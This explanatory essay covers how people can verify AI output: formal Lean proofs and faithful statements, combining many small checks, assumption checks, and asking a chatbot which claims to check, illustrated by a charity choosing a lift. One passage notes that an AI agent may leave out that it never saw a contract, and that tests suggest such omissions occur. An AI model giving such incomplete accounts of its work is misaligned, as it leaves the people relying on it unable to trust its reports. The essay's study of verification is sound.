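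The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. It says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at negative even integers, has a real part of 1/2. The definitions matter too, because if the zeta function were defined wrongly, the theorem would be about a different function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes the project that added the definition and the statement to Mathlib, before anyone had a proof. The project also proved familiar facts about the function as defined, such as ζ(2) = π²/6. These are good checks because a wrong definition would probably have failed at least one.

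Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to the theorems as stated in Lean, with an explanation of why they have the intended meaning.

Understanding the proof takes much longer. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of three AI tools, was 265 pages long two days after the announcement and still relied on 13 assumptions that it didn't prove outright. A reader who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can skip that work.

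### When the computer checks a different claim

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because other people had already written and vetted the formal statement. Often the AI writes both the statement and the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such proofs, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

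According to the post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper says it proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who sees that Lean code is attached but doesn't read it could easily believe that a computer has checked the proof of the conjecture.

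Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, separate the author's claim from the formal version that the software checks. The software's verdict is reliable for the formal version, but it says nothing about whether that version matches the claim. They list mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues documented in AI-translated mathematics:

- A formal estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the text had *m* + 4.
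- Lean treats the lower bound of an empty set as zero, which made an undefined quantity look defined.
- A translation read "odd" as "prime", and Lean still accepted the result as a valid statement.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful. People can still settle particular cases, as they did for a translation of the Riemann hypothesis. Agreement between several AI models is poor evidence that a translation is faithful, because they may all misread the claim in the same way.

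One test that Eigner and colleagues recommend would be useful well beyond mathematics. They change one assumption or number and run the check again. If the check still passes when it should fail, it never used that item. The charity could do the same with a spreadsheet a chatbot built to compare the lifts. Entering £6,000 for lift A's service plan should change the recommendation to lift B. If it doesn't, the formula may contain a mistake. If it does, the charity has also confirmed that the recommendation depends on that price.

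### Many small checks or one large one?

Most arguments have no formal version, so a reader has to decide whether to check the whole or only some of its parts. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use a mathematical model to work out when several small checks are better than one large one. Suppose a false claim passes a properly done check with probability at most *q*, and a person does the check properly with probability at least *c*. Then a false claim passes with probability at most

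1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

These limits multiply over several checks, so a series of weak checks can be stronger than one good check. But a true claim also has to pass every check, and at each one the AI may answer poorly or the person may make a mistake.

In one worked example, an AI claims to have multiplied two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Repeating the whole multiplication would be a perfect check if done without mistakes, but people are assumed to get it right only 93.8% of the time. A quicker test is to multiply both the original matrices and the AI's answer by a random list of numbers and compare the results. This exposes a wrong answer at least half of the time.

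| | One full check | Five quick checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (at most) | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers accepted (at least) | 93.8% | 91.1% |

Only the five quick checks are guaranteed to meet a target of accepting at most 5% of wrong answers and at least 90% of correct ones. This result depends on how hard the full check is. If the full check were half as demanding, it would accept at most 3.4% of wrong answers and at least 96.6% of correct ones, and there would be little reason to split it. For splitting to help, the small checks must be so much easier than the full one that they make up for the reader having less time for each. An expert who can do the full check reliably may gain nothing from splitting it.

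Each small check also needs a good chance of exposing an error. A wrong matrix product fails at least half of the random tests, wherever the mistake is. But if a conference schedule breaks one of its 40 requirements, checking one at random finds the problem only one time in 40. The organiser would need 119 random checks, with repeats allowed, to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, whereas checking each requirement once would find it.

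Some everyday checks are more like the matrix test. If a company's four quarterly figures don't add up to its annual total, at least one of the five numbers is wrong, so a single sum tests them all. Readers of AI output can look for sums like this, although two errors may cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues did not test human readers, and they assumed how difficult each check in their example would be. They also cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

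### Habits for finding what matters

Intelligence analysts use a routine called a key-assumptions check to find the claims a conclusion depends on. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a CIA handbook, tells analysts to write down their conclusion and list all its assumptions, stated or unstated. They then ask why each assumption should be true and what could make it false, and keep only those the conclusion needs. In one of the handbook's examples, the 2002 hunt for the Washington sniper, many people assumed the killer was a lone man in a white van, but there were two men in a blue car.

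The routine is similar to Dewar's method for plans, and it can find unstated assumptions that U-Lens can't, because U-Lens only highlights doubtful text. If the chatbot never says that the two service plans cover the same repairs, U-Lens has nothing to highlight, but someone who asks what the comparison takes for granted might notice the assumption. There is little evidence that the routine works, though. A 2016 RAND review found that US intelligence agencies didn't systematically evaluate whether techniques of this kind worked.

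Writers can help readers choose what to check. Luke Muehlhauser's "Reasoning Transparency" (2017), a guide written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asks writers to open with their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. They should also say when they haven't checked something. People can ask a chatbot to write this way, for example by requesting the claims its recommendation depends on and the source of each.

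The guide is based on experience rather than experiments, and nobody seems to have tested whether documents like it help readers choose better what to check. Such documents might even lead readers to check less. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a confidence score for each step of the AI's reasoning opened fewer links than people who saw no scores.

A third habit is to ask what would change the conclusion. The closest test of this is Lord, Lepper and Preston's *Considering the Opposite* (1984), in which people with strong views on the death penalty judged studies of whether it deters murder. They were much less biased when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction, while telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference.

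This is only indirect support for the habit, because the participants were judging evidence, not choosing what to check. But it suggests that a specific question works better than a general instruction to be careful. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people likewise found far more defects when they looked for a particular risk than when they checked in general. The charity could ask, "What would lift A's service plan have to cost for us to choose lift B?" The answer is anything above £4,000, so the charity knows which number to confirm and how precisely.

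People also have to remember to ask the question. An hour of training in argument analysis had no lasting effect on von der Mühlen's students four weeks later, so it may be safer to include the question on the form that staff fill in before a purchase.

### Letting the model choose what gets checked

The easiest method is to ask the chatbot which claims its conclusion depends on most. Its answer may include something the charity doesn't know, such as that lift service plans often exclude parts. But if the charity checks only the claims on the chatbot's list, any important claim missing from the list will go unchecked.

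This is a good trade if the list includes the important errors often enough. Suppose the service price is wrong and the charity can check five of the 40 claims. Random checks would include the price 12.5% of the time. If the chatbot's list of five claims includes the price 80% of the time, checking that list is far better.

The same misunderstanding could both cause an error and keep it off the list. An agent that doesn't mention that it never saw lift A's contract may also fail to list the price as something to confirm, and OpenAI's tests suggest that such omissions do happen. If such errors appeared on the list only 10% of the time, the charity would do slightly better with random checks.

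One precaution is to use one of the five checks on a random unlisted claim. Zhang and colleagues recommend something similar, because checking a fixed share of claims at random gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the AI answers. For a single document, the guarantee is weak, because one random check among 35 unlisted claims has about a 3% chance of hitting the one that matters. An organisation that reviews hundreds of answers would gain more, since it could learn how often the lists leave out something important.

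Readers probably do better when they decide what matters before they see the answer. The charity could write, "We want the lift that costs less over ten years, so we need both service prices and what each plan covers." It can then add items from the chatbot's list to its own, without dropping any that the chatbot left out.

The most careful methods write down what needs to be checked before the checking starts. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib before the proof existed. Eigner and colleagues freeze the list of claims before running any tool, so that nobody can quietly swap a hard claim for an easier one. In Zhang's example, the organiser lists the schedule's requirements before questioning the AI.

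Nobody seems to have tested this with ordinary readers of AI answers. It should work best when people know enough about their decision to list everything it depends on. When they don't, comparing their list with the chatbot's helps. If the chatbot adds that lift A needs a stronger floor, the charity has something new to check. If it leaves out what the plans cover, the charity can ask how it compared the prices without that information.
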